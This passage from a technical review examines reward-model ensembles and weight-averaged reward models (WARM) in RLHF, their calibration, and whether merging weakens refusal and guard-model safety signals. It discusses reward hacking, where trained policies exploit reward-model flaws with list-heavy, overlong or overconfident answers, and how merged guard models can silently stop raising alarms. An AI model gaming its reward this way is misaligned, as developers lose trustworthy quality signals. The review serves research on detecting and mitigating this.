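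No one seems to have published a close replication that uses official instruction-tuned models and measures ECE on every blend. When Khan and colleagues scaled a single task vector, accuracy halfway between the released weights and the fine-tuned model was 6.9 points above the straight line between the two models' accuracies, which supports the accuracy gains. But their fine-tuned model was already well calibrated, with an ECE of 4.0%, so blending had little overconfidence to correct. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) blended a very small language model with its tuned version and measured only task scores. The best blend averaged 41.5% over six tasks, compared with 41.4% for each parent, a difference described in the paper as too small to establish a general benefit.

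## How much does disagreement between reward models reveal?

A reward model scores a language model's responses by how much people would probably like them. To build one, developers show people pairs of responses to the same prompt and fine-tune a language model to give the preferred response the higher score. They then use the scores to train another language model, called the policy, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The policy learns to write whatever scores well, including bad responses that the reward model overrates. Past a certain point, the scores keep rising while the responses get worse, which is called reward hacking or overoptimisation.

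If several reward models make different mistakes, a wide spread in their scores can be a sign that one of them has overrated a bad response. Merging the models leaves a single score with no spread. How much that matters depends on how well the spread identified bad responses before the merge.

### Three ways to combine scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning the scores of k reward models into one. With R_i for the score from model i, the rules are

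mean: R_mean = (1/k) Σ R_i

worst case: R_worst = min R_i

variance penalty: R_pen = R_mean − λ · (1/k) Σ (R_i − R_mean)².

Suppose five reward models all give response A a score of 3, while four of them give response B a 6 and the fifth gives it −4. B ranks higher under the mean rule, 4 to 3, but A ranks higher under the worst-case rule, 3 to −4. A also ranks higher under the variance penalty with λ = 0.1, because B's variance of 16 lowers its score from 4 to 2.4, while A's stays at 3.

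The mean rule ignores disagreement between the reward models, but it can still beat a single model because the models' separate errors partly cancel. Measuring how much the disagreement helps therefore requires comparing the mean rule with the other two rules, not just comparing an ensemble with a single model.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula,

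R = −β log( (1/k) Σ exp(−R_i/β) ).

The formula describes an adversary who shifts weight towards the members with the lowest scores, and a larger β limits that shift more. A very large β gives the mean, and a β near zero gives the worst case. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). Otherwise, the variance penalty can push the result below every member's score. With λ = 1, response B above would get −12, although no member scored it below −4.

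Hahami and colleagues also point out that a variance estimated from five members has a typical error of about 71%. With ten members, the same formula gives 47%. So even if the true variance identified every bad response, a small ensemble would give only a rough estimate of it.

A reward model's scores also have no natural zero. The usual training method assumes that people prefer response a to response b with probability

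P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(a) − R(b)))),

which depends only on the difference. Adding 10 to every score for one prompt therefore changes none of the model's predictions. But if one model scores two responses 2 and 1, and another scores them 11 and 12, the worst-case rule always follows the first model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, deal with this by adding a small training penalty that keeps the two scores in each pair close to zero in total.

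### Does disagreement track error?

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) studied reward models that judge summaries. All members of an ensemble started from the same pretrained language model. They differed in the random starting values of their final layer and in their training data, since each skipped a random half of the comparisons and counted the rest twice.

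The ensemble's average probabilities were well calibrated, but the disagreement among its members was much less useful. In one test, Gleave and Irving used an ensemble to choose 4,096 comparisons for training, each time taking the one its members disagreed about most out of 16 random candidates. Training on these comparisons gave no better accuracy than training on randomly chosen ones.

That could have happened because all the comparisons were about equally informative, so they ran a second test in which they knew the correct probabilities. They trained a reward model on all the human data, treated its predictions as the truth, and trained new ensembles on labels sampled from those predictions. The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, the highest value they found. A correlation of 0.36 accounts for about 13% of the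 variation in the ranking of errors.

An ensemble can therefore have the right total uncertainty while the disagreement between its members reveals little about where it lacks knowledge. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they came from one pretrained model, but they could not test this because they had no separately pretrained ensemble to compare with.

### Disagreement as a brake on reward hacking

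Coste and colleagues tested whether disagreement between reward models is good enough to prevent reward hacking. They treated a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of quality and used it to label the training data for reward models with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five members, fine-tuned from one pretrained model on identical data. The members differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

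In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger n gives the reward model more chances to pick a response it overrates. Coste and colleagues went up to n = 12,500. With 44-million-parameter reward models, all three rules beat single models on the gold score, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. But with noisy labels, the mean rule eventually picked worse responses as n grew, while the other two rules, which take disagreement between the models into account, did not.

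They also trained policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy's weights and can move it much further from its starting point. The worst-case and variance-penalty rules reduced reward hacking but didn't stop it. Stopping it also required a KL penalty, which lowers the policy's reward as its output distribution moves away from the original. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough with either rule. With a single reward model, the weight had to be 0.2, which reduced quality considerably.

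With noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5 times during PPO under the mean rule, but only about 20% under the variance penalty. This fits the idea that a policy trained on the mean drifts towards responses that only some members overrate.

The same gold model labelled the data and scored the results, which makes the test somewhat easy. If it overrated long answers, for example, the test would have counted long answers as good.

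### Different fine-tuning or different pretraining?

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences instead, and varied how much the reward models in an ensemble had in common. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of text each model saw. They then fine-tuned each one five times per task, producing 25 reward models for each task and size. The 25 were almost interchangeable on ordinary test data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

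They built ensembles of five reward models that differed either in their fine-tuning seeds alone or in their pretraining seeds. For each prompt, an ensemble chose the best of 64 summaries or 32 assistant replies. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which a larger reward model preferred the chosen response to one from the original policy. "Penalised" means the ensemble's mean score minus the standard deviation.

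| Task and model size | Single model | Fine-tuning seeds, mean | Fine-tuning seeds, penalised | Pretraining seeds, mean | Pretraining seeds, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220M | 68.5 | 70.0 | 70.3 | 72.1 | 73.1 |
| Summaries, 770M | 79.2 | 81.4 | 81.6 | 85.0 | 84.7 |
| Summaries, 3B | 85.3 | 87.3 | 87.2 | 90.0 | 89.5 |
| Replies, 220M | 72.7 | 74.1 | 73.5 | 75.2 | 74.8 |
| Replies, 770M | 75.9 | 77.6 | 77.2 | 79.2 | 77.9 |
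| Replies, 3B | 77.9 | 80.5 | 78.8 | 81.6 | 79.7 |

Ensembles with different pretraining seeds did better in every row. But penalising disagreement improved only three of the twelve ensembles and made the other nine slightly worse. Nearly all of the benefit came from averaging the scores, which doesn't use their spread.

This differs from Coste and colleagues' result with noisy labels, perhaps because choosing among 64 responses puts far less optimization pressure on a reward model than choosing among 12,500. The smallest summary models, which were the least accurate, also gained the most from the penalty.

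In reinforcement learning, quality fell most often with single reward models and least often with the pretraining ensembles, but the advantage of separate pretraining was less consistent. When models were trained to summarize with the weakest KL penalty, the 770M ensembles that averaged their scores reached 2.04 with different pretraining seeds and 1.56 with different fine-tuning seeds, on the larger reward model's scale. The 3B ensembles scored nearly the same, at 2.37 and 2.36, while a single 3B model reached 1.73.

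Even the reward models in the pretraining ensembles shared errors. In the human data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected assistant replies were lists. After a policy was trained against an ensemble, about half of its replies were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy to write factually accurate news summaries, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

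All members of the ensemble rewarded these habits, so comparing their scores did not reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation is that ensembles capture uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses in the training data, but far from that data their members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Reinforcement learning tends to push a policy far from the training data.

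### How much of the variance is real?

Reward models can also appear to disagree more than they do. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, had ten identically trained reward models score the same pairs of responses on a scale from 1 to 20. They measured the variance of the ten scores for the better response in each pair, then the variance of the difference between the two responses' scores. Any constant that a model adds to both scores cancels in the difference.

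| Kind of prompt | Median variance of the score | Median variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Hard chat | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 |

If the models' errors on the two responses were unrelated and about equally large, the difference between the scores would have roughly twice the variance of a single score. It has far less, so most of the variance in single scores comes from something that a model adds to both scores. Chat has the lowest variance in single scores but the highest in differences.

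The ten models also shared nearly all their weights. Each consisted of a linear scoring layer, or "head", on top of the same frozen copy of Gemma-2B, and the ten heads had only 20,480 trainable weights in total. The heads could weight Gemma's features differently, but if those features left out something about a response, none of the heads could take it into account.

Low variance in the differences doesn't mean that the models are right. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested an ensemble of five larger reward models on the same benchmark. The ensemble ranked 96% of the chat pairs correctly but only 50% of the hard chat pairs, no better than guessing. Banerjee and colleagues measured different models, but if the ten heads were similarly poor at hard chat, they agreed more closely there than on ordinary chat even though they were wrong more often.

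How a developer uses the variance also matters. In a second experiment, Banerjee and colleagues put twenty heads on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and used them to train policies with PPO. They compared the variance penalty, at λ = 0.1, with a rule that centres the scores for each prompt and divides them by their variance. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy allowed to move furthest from its starting point, the chance of ending up worse than the original was 64% with plain PPO, 62% with the penalty and 5% with division. For a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy, the figures were 38%, 37% and 25%.

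In simulations with known true variances, the penalty again failed to help. With 100 possible responses, the risk of doing worse than the original policy was 19% without the penalty, 20% at λ = 0.1 and 33% at λ = 1. With the variance-weighted method, it was 7%. The failure of a variance penalty is therefore weak evidence that the disagreement contains no information, because the problem may be how the penalty uses that information.

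Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, tried a related method that multiplies the KL penalty by the variance. They trained 80 policies with this method and 80 with plain PPO, and true rewards varied less among the first group. This result is harder to interpret because the method can also make the KL penalty stronger overall. If a typical variance is around 4, the penalty becomes about four times as strong, and policies that stay closer to their common starting point will vary less anyway.

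### Reward models that report their own uncertainty

A single reward model can also learn to output its own uncertainty. The Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model (PURM) of Sun and colleagues gives each response a mean score μ and a spread σ. It predicts human preferences by averaging over both distributions:

The probability that a is preferred to b is the average of 1/(1 + exp(−z)), where z is drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ_a − μ_b and variance σ_a² + σ_b².

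The reward model can learn the spread of its scores from ordinary comparisons alone. If it scores the preferred response 2 points below the other, it gives the human choice a probability of 0.12 when the spread is zero, but close to 0.5 when the spread is very wide. The loss therefore falls when the model widens the spread on pairs it ranks wrongly or narrows it on pairs it ranks correctly.

PURM measures uncertainty by how much a response's score distribution overlaps with those of many other responses, rather than using σ directly. It subtracts a multiple of the average overlap from the reward. Sun and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with each reward model and compared its replies with GPT-4o's. The highest win rate during training was 54.7% with PURM, 49.1% with a single ordinary reward model, and 47.0% to 50.3% with ensembles of five under the three rules.

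They also tested whether uncertainty rises on unfamiliar data, using two mathematics datasets, one of legal questions, one in Chinese and one in Japanese. PURM was more uncertain on these than on ordinary chat, while the ensemble's spread was about the same on every dataset. They calculated that spread from raw scores, so constant offsets between the ensemble's models may have hidden part of any rise on unfamiliar data.

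The overlap measure has its own weakness, which is that a response with an extremely high score can look certain just because few others score as highly. Two distributions with σ = 1 overlap completely when their means are equal, but the measure falls to 0.14 when the means are 4 points apart. Reward hacking produces responses with such extreme scores, and PURM would catch them only if σ grew along with the score. The overlap still worked better than σ alone in Sun and colleagues' experiments.

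Other methods attach intervals to the scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) sets their width with conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to find a width that covers a chosen share of the true values. Policy training then treats a reward with a wide interval as noisy. Standard conformal guarantees apply to responses that resemble the held-out examples, but a policy's responses move away from those examples during training.

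Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, shrinks rewards when an ensemble of value estimates disagrees or when human ratings conflict. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in small grid worlds with simulated raters. The method assumes that the error in the reward is never large where disagreement is small. That assumption failed for the language reward models in Eisenstein and colleagues' study, which had large errors but little disagreement on lists and overlong summaries.

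### Does a shared start weaken the signal?

Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model are the easiest to merge. If Gleave and Irving are right, disagreement between these models also reveals the least, so merging them would destroy little of value. Eisenstein and colleagues had other reward models rescore the responses that one reward model had picked, so their data allow a fairly direct test of this.

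A 3B reward model picked the best of 64 summaries and gave its picks an average score of 2.88. Reward models that shared its pretraining gave the same summaries an average of 2.63, and those with different pretraining gave them 2.35. The related models thus revealed 0.25 points of inflation, a little under half of the 0.53 revealed by the unrelated ones. Across both tasks and all three model sizes, with the largest number of responses to choose from, the related models revealed between 27% and 59% of the inflation that the unrelated ones did, and this share rose with model size on both tasks. Even the unrelated models had learned from the same preference data, so the real inflation may have been larger.

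Sharing a starting model therefore weakens the signal from disagreement considerably, at least in models of up to 3 billion parameters, but doesn't remove it. Coste and colleagues curbed reward hacking with ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, and the twenty heads that made PPO safer shared a backbone. *RewardUQ* (2026), a side-by-side comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, found that model size and the choice of starting model mattered most for a combined measure of accuracy and confidence, and that most earlier work would have done better to start from models already tuned for reward modelling. Choosing a good shared starting model might improve an ensemble's uncertainty estimates more than making its members more varied.

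Merging isn't a realistic option for the reward models whose disagreement is most informative. Eisenstein and colleagues' pretraining ensembles began from different random weights, and averaging such models would probably fail, as it did for the graph networks of Vieira and colleagues. Heads on one frozen backbone are at the other extreme. Their scores are linear in the weights that differ, so averaging the weights of the ten Gemma heads would give exactly the mean of their scores for every response. That merge would keep all the benefit of averaging and lose only the variance between the scores.

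## What is lost when reward models are averaged into one?

Heads on a frozen backbone are an unusually easy case. Developers normally fine-tune a reward model's whole network, so its scores aren't linear in the weights. Averaging the weights of several such models removes the spread of their scores, and the merged model's score can differ from their mean. *WARM* ("weight averaged reward models"), by Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), was the first paper to merge reward models this way. The team wanted the benefits of an ensemble while running only one network.

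### How WARM builds a reward model

WARM starts from a single pretrained language model. Ramé and colleagues first fine-tuned it to write summaries, then added a scoring layer and trained only that layer. Every reward model therefore began with the same trained scoring layer instead of a random one, which helps keep their later weights compatible.

From there they ran ten separate fine-tunings on the same preference data. The runs differed in data order, learning rate and dropout rate (dropout switches off random units during training). Some also began from earlier checkpoints of the summary-writing stage, which made the results more varied. They ranked the ten reward models by accuracy on unfamiliar summaries and averaged the weights of the best ones, as in a model soup.

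Averaging two checkpoints from one fine-tuning run gave lower accuracy than averaging separate runs. Early checkpoints were too weak, and late ones were too similar to each other.

### Summaries, swapped labels and reinforcement learning

The task was to summarise Reddit posts. A large version of Google's PaLM language model, rather than people, labelled the better summary in each pair, and the reward models were much smaller PaLM models. The main accuracy test used 92,000 pairs of summaries written by other models. With two parent models, averaging their weights and averaging their scores gave nearly the same accuracy, and both beat the parents by less than one percentage point.

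When Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels, the weight average reproduced fewer of the swapped labels than the two-member ensemble did, meaning it had memorised fewer errors. It was also slightly less accurate on the correctly labelled training pairs, but more accurate on the unfamiliar summaries, by at most about two points across the pairs of models they tried.

Reward models from separate runs disagree partly because they memorise different errors. Losing this part of the disagreement does no harm if the merged model has also dropped the errors that caused it.

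The advantage looked larger when the reward models were used to pick from many summaries. In best-of-n sampling with up to 1,000 summaries per post, a larger "control" reward model gave higher scores to the summaries picked by the six-model average than to those picked by the two-model average. Both averages did better than the two-member ensemble and the best single models. It was also hard to know which single model to use, since in one test the second most accurate model picked better summaries than the most accurate one.

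The PaLM labeller also compared summaries from policies trained with reinforcement learning. After 3,500 steps, the policy trained with the six-model average won 99.8% of comparisons against its starting point. It won 79.4% against a policy trained for 3,000 steps with the best single reward model. Reward hacking still set in eventually. Averaging ten models delayed it further but didn't raise peak performance, perhaps because the four extra models were less accurate.

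The 79.4% win rate is weaker evidence than it appears. The labeller that judged the policies had also labelled the reward models' training data, so the result shows that the policy matched that labeller's preferences but would not reveal flaws in them. Ramé and colleagues also chose the 3,500-step policy because it had the highest win rate against the starting point. The control reward model gives some independent support because it was larger and was pretrained separately.

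### Why features that few runs learn count for less

The Taylor expansion explains why a weight average and an ensemble of similar parents give similar scores, but not why the weight average memorises fewer errors. Ramé and colleagues explain that with a simplified two-layer network, in which the first layer picks out features of a response and the second turns them into a score.

Suppose each training run learns a feature with probability p and otherwise does not learn it at all. A run that learns the feature has a 1 for it in both layers, and any other run has a 0 in both. The feature's effect on the score is the product of the two entries, so it is 1 in the runs that learned the feature and 0 in the rest. An ensemble averages these products, and with many runs the average approaches p.

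Weight averaging works on each layer separately, before the multiplication. The averaged first layer has p for the feature, the averaged second layer also has p, and the product is p². If feature j changes the score by s_j when a run has learned it, the two totals are

ensemble: p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + …

weight average: p₁²s₁ + p₂²s₂ + …

The table shows a feature that adds 1 to the score.

| Share of runs that learn the feature | Effect in the ensemble | Effect in the weight average | Variance between runs |
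|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

A swapped label that one run happens to memorise is like a feature with a low p, so averaging the weights nearly removes it.

In each row, the weight average equals the ensemble's mean minus the variance, because p² = p − p(1−p). For features of this size, averaging the weights therefore has the same effect as a variance penalty with λ = 1, without anyone having to compute the variance. The merged model keeps some information about the parents' disagreement, since it gives a lower reward to features that only a few of them reward.

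Weight averaging no longer matches a variance penalty when a feature lowers the score. Suppose one run in five learns to spot invented facts and subtracts 1 from the score for them. The ensemble's mean is −0.2, and a variance penalty with λ = 1 lowers it to −0.36. The weight average gives −0.04. Weight averaging shrinks every rare feature towards zero, so it discounts a warning from a minority of the parents as strongly as their errors.

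The full reduction also requires many parents. With M parents, the expected effect of the feature is p² + p(1−p)/M. For p = 0.2, the effect is 0.12 with two parents and 0.07 with six, compared with 0.20 in an ensemble of any size. This may partly explain why six parents did better than two.

A developer also can't recover the disagreement between runs from the merged score. A score of 0.36 could come from a feature worth 0.36 that every run learned, one worth 1 that 60% of runs learned, or one worth 4 that 30% learned. The variance between runs would be 0, 0.24 and 3.36 respectively.

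The derivation assumes that features are unrelated and that each run learns a feature fully or not at all. For a network with L layers, Ramé and colleagues suggest that p² becomes p^L. If that were exactly right, a feature learned by 90% of runs would keep only 3% of its effect in a 32-layer network, and weight averaging would hardly work for large language models. It does work, probably because the averaged models inherit most of their features from the same pretrained model. The formula's prediction of which features shrink is therefore more believable than its prediction of how much they shrink.

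Shrinking rewards can also make the KL penalty relatively stronger during policy training. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying all rewards by c has the same effect as dividing the KL penalty's weight by c. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of responses identically and still train different policies. If every feature had p = 0.7, a weight average would give 70% of the ensemble's rewards, and the KL weight of 0.003 that Ramé and colleagues used would act like 0.0043.

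This stronger effective penalty could explain some of WARM's resistance to reward hacking, but probably not all of it. When Ramé and colleagues varied the KL weight, the best policies trained with WARM had moved further from their starting point than the best ones trained with a single reward model. Rescaling the rewards would change how far a policy moves at a given KL weight, but not the distance at which its quality peaks.

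### An example with three parents

Suppose three reward models score two responses as follows.

| | Parent 1 | Parent 2 | Parent 3 | Mean | Variance | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Response B | 5 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 6 | −1 |

Training a policy on the mean does not favor A over B. With a variance penalty, A is three points ahead. The worst-case rule also gives 2 and −1. Coste and colleagues justify that rule by hoping that at least one member doesn't overrate the response, and here parent 3 may be that member.

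If the parents' weights are close together, the merged model scores both responses about 2, as the mean does. The general formula from Hahami and colleagues can't restore the difference, because when it is given a single score, it returns that score for any β.

If the parents are further apart, the merged score for B could differ from 2, but not in a dependable direction. In the two-layer network, the scores 5, 2 and −1 can arise in several ways:

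- All three parents give B a base score of −1. Parents 1 and 2 have learned a merit worth 3, and parent 1 has learned another merit worth 3. The merged model gives −1 + 3 × 4/9 + 3 × 1/9 ≈ 0.7.
- All three give a base score of 2. Parent 1 has learned a merit worth 3, and parent 3 a flaw worth −3. The merged model gives 2 + 3 × 1/9 − 3 × 1/9 = 2.
- All three give a base score of 5. Parents 2 and 3 have learned a flaw worth −3, and parent 3 has learned another. The merged model gives 5 − 3 × 4/9 − 3 × 1/9 ≈ 3.3.

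The parents disagree by the same amount in all three cases, but the merged model ranks B below A in the first, level with A in the second and above A in the third. In the third case, averaging the weights favors B because few parents detected its flaws.

### Is WARM better than an ensemble that uses disagreement?

The experiments in *WARM* can't show what is lost when reward models are averaged into one, because the ensemble used for comparison only averaged its members' scores and didn't use their disagreement. *WARM* averaged the weights of up to ten reward models but, to save computation, limited the ensemble to two. The fairest comparison is therefore between a weight average and an ensemble of the same two models. In that comparison, the weight average had the better control reward in both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning.

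Trying the worst-case rule would have taken almost no extra work, since both scores were already available. Two members are too few to test a variance penalty well, though, because a variance estimated from two members has a typical error of 141%, by the formula that Hahami and colleagues use.

Ramé and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that averaging gives up some advantages of an ensemble, which can use disagreement among its members to estimate uncertainty and limit how far the policy drifts, and can combine reward models with different architectures and pretraining. They cite Eisenstein and colleagues, however, to argue that taking a plain mean of the ensemble's scores often performs about as well as rules that use disagreement.

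That reply is only partly convincing, because Coste and colleagues found that using disagreement helped when labels were noisy, and noisy labels are among the main problems WARM is meant to solve.

A later experiment provides the missing comparison indirectly. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, trained Llama-3-8B policies with WARM and with ensembles under all three rules. They used GPT-4 to compare each policy with one trained by their own method, EPPO, rather than comparing the policies with each other. EPPO penalises a change in the model's final layer that tends to accompany reward hacking. The table gives each policy's score against EPPO in percent, counting a tie as half a win.

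| Reward used in training | Helpful chat | Harmless chat | AlpacaFarm instructions | Summaries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 15.5 | 16.0 | 22.0 | 23.5 | 19.3 |
| Ensemble, mean | 22.5 | 22.5 | 29.5 | 34.0 | 27.1 |
| Ensemble, worst case | 33.5 | 25.0 | 39.0 | 31.0 | 32.1 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 25.5 | 24.0 | 36.0 | 42.0 | 31.9 |
| WARM | 27.5 | 29.0 | 33.0 | 40.0 | 32.4 |

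WARM did better than the mean ensemble on all four test sets. On average it matched the two rules that use disagreement, although each beat it on two of the four sets. This is consistent with weight averaging acting partly like a variance penalty, but other explanations are possible. Scores against a common opponent also don't reliably predict which method would win a direct match, so the differences of a few points mean little.

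*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports a less favourable result. In iterated RLHF, developers repeatedly collect preferences on the latest policy's responses, train a new reward model and retrain the policy. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with 70-million-parameter reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They compared three options: the latest reward model alone, an average of the weights of all the reward models so far, and an ensemble of those models.

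The weight average and the mean ensemble performed about the same, except at moderate distances from the starting policy. The mean ensemble had no significant advantage over the latest reward model. Training one reward model on the pooled preference data from all rounds worked better than any of these. With 160-million-parameter reward models, the mean and worst-case ensembles improved the most and nearly matched the model trained on pooled data.

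This was a harder setting for weight averaging than the original one. Each parent had learned from a different policy's responses and started with a random scoring layer, whereas the original WARM parents shared their data and a trained scoring layer. WARM may therefore have shown no advantage because it needs closely related parents.

### Faults that all the parents share

Ramé and colleagues note that a merged reward model is likely to keep a fault that all its parent models have, such as a preference for long summaries. In the two-layer network, a feature that all the parents have has p = 1 and keeps its full effect, while the effects of rarer features shrink. It therefore makes up a larger share of the reward than it does in an ensemble.

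A policy under strong optimisation pressure might then exploit the shared faults more. Lamparth and colleagues found a similar shift when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a penalty on length. Its responses became shorter but expressed more confidence, and it answered fewer factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. The experiment used one reward model and no merging, so it shows only that blocking one way of getting a high score can push a policy towards another.

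### Are the merged model's preference probabilities calibrated?

The difference between two scores implies a probability that people prefer one response to the other, so the expected calibration error (ECE) applies to reward models as it does to classifiers. *RewardUQ* includes every pair in both orders when computing ECE, because the probabilities that a beats b and that b beats a must add up to one.

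No one seems to have published the expected calibration error (ECE) of a merged reward model. Ramé and colleagues mention poor calibration as a cause of reward hacking, since a reward model may give extreme scores to unfamiliar responses. But they evaluate WARM, their weight-averaged reward model, by accuracy, control reward and win rate.

Their two-layer account suggests that the merged model would be less confident than an ensemble of its parents. If an ensemble's scores for two responses differ by 3, it gives the higher-scoring one a probability of 0.95. With every feature at p = 0.7, the merged model's scores would differ by only 2.1, and the probability would be 0.89. This lower confidence would improve calibration if the ensemble was overconfident and harm it otherwise. However, in Wortsman and colleagues' CLIP models, the ensemble improved calibration and the soup didn't, which is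 a reason not to rely on this prediction.

A single reward model can be overconfident. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang et al., 2026) gives an example in which the prompt asks for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Barbora Strýcová and Hsieh Su-wei won the women's doubles together, so both are correct answers, but Skywork V1, a widely used reward model, gave Strýcová −1.7 and Hsieh −8.2. Read as a logit, that difference gives a probability of 0.998 that people prefer the first answer to the second. Weight averaging would help if the preference came from a quirk of one training run, but not if every run had picked up the same preference from the data.

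Two 2026 papers report calibration error for reward models, but on different tasks, so their figures aren't comparable. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* tests whether models can rate responses as bad, normal or good. On this task, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had an expected calibration error of 26.7%, and a version trained to predict probabilities over quality levels had 5.2%. *WildReward* tests whether a model can predict which of two responses is better, and reports an error of 2.8% after fitting Platt scaling on half of the test data and evaluating it on the other half. Neither paper describes its model as merged, but the same Platt scaling would work on a merged reward model and needs only some labelled pairs.

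A merged reward model could have a low ECE on ordinary preference pairs and still be badly wrong about the responses that a trained policy produces. According to Wolf and colleagues, earlier work found reward models poorly calibrated at high rewards, and training pushes a policy toward high-reward responses. Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking any correction for reward-model bias on responses selected or trained with the corrected reward. The same check would suit a merged reward model.

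Calibration also depends on the source of the labels. If a quarter of them are swapped, the label matches people's preference with a probability of only 0.75, even for a pair on which they would all agree. A reward model perfectly calibrated to those labels is therefore underconfident about what people prefer.

Even if a merged reward model were well calibrated, its output wouldn't show that its parents disagreed, and the same is true of a merged classifier. In the three-parent example, the parents give A a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being preferred to B. A merged model that gives both responses a score of 2 puts that chance at 50%, just as it would if all three parents had given 50%.

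### Use in released models

Google has used merged reward models outside research experiments, to train its open-weight Gemma 3 models. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), their reinforcement learning stage built on an improved version of WARM and used weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback. Other rewards came from running the model's code and checking its answers to mathematics problems, neither of which requires a learned model of human preference.

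Google developed both WARM and Gemma 3, so Gemma 3 is little evidence of how common the method is elsewhere. It also doesn't show what the averaging contributed, because Google changed several parts of the training recipe at once. Hu and colleagues found that the tuned Gemma 3 models were far more overconfident than their base models on multiple-choice questions. Nothing suggests that the merged reward models caused this, but using them in training evidently didn't prevent it.

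## Do the warning signals of safety-tuned models survive merging?

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and they train separate classifiers, called guard models, to flag harmful text. Merging can change how often these models refuse requests or flag text. It can also damage a model's ranking, so that harmful inputs no longer get higher risk scores than harmless ones. Even if the ranking stays intact, the scores can shift, so that a threshold chosen for a parent model flags different inputs after the merge.

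A shift in a guard model's scores can stop alarms without changing its AUROC. Suppose the model gives a harmful message a logit of 3, for a risk score of 0.95, and the system raises an alarm above 0.9. If merging multiplies every logit by 0.7, the logit becomes 2.1 and the score 0.89, so the message no longer triggers the alarm. The same happens to every other input that the parent scored between 0.90 and 0.96. AUROC stays the same because the order of the inputs hasn't changed. Lowering the threshold to 0.82 would restore the original alarms, but only a developer who had compared the merged model's scores with the parent's would know to do this.

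### Toxicity and hazardous knowledge in blended models

Hu and colleagues also ran two safety tests on their blends of tuned and base models, which had recovered some calibration. ToxiGen is a collection of machine-generated statements, many of them subtly hateful, and a higher score is safer. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge, so a lower score is safer. The table gives some of the results in percent.

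| λ | Gemma-3-12B, ToxiGen | Gemma-3-12B, WMDP | Qwen2.5-7B, ToxiGen | Qwen2.5-7B, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.3 | 43.2 | 57.8 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (tuned) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

Merging 90% of the tuned model's weights with 10% of the base model's cut Gemma's ToxiGen score from 86.4 to 58.2 and Qwen's from 82.8 to 58.1. These drops are far larger than linear interpolation between the base and tuned scores would predict, which gives about 82 for Gemma and 81 for Qwen.

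In Hu and colleagues' table, some blends score as less safe than their base model, although the paper concludes that none are. All nine Qwen blends score below the Qwen base on ToxiGen, at 57.8 to 59.3 against 60.3. On WMDP, all nine Gemma blends and six of the nine Qwen blends show more hazardous knowledge than their base models. These differences are at most 2.6 points, and some may be noise.

Hu and colleagues also argue that the base model sets a "safety floor", because anyone can already download it and a blend therefore adds no new risk. But a blend may be more useful than the base to someone with bad intentions. The Gemma blend at 0.9, for example, follows instructions almost as well as the tuned model and far better than the base. A developer who replaces a tuned model with a blend also needs to know how the two compare, not how the blend compares with the base. Hu and colleagues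 do advise thorough safety testing before deployment.

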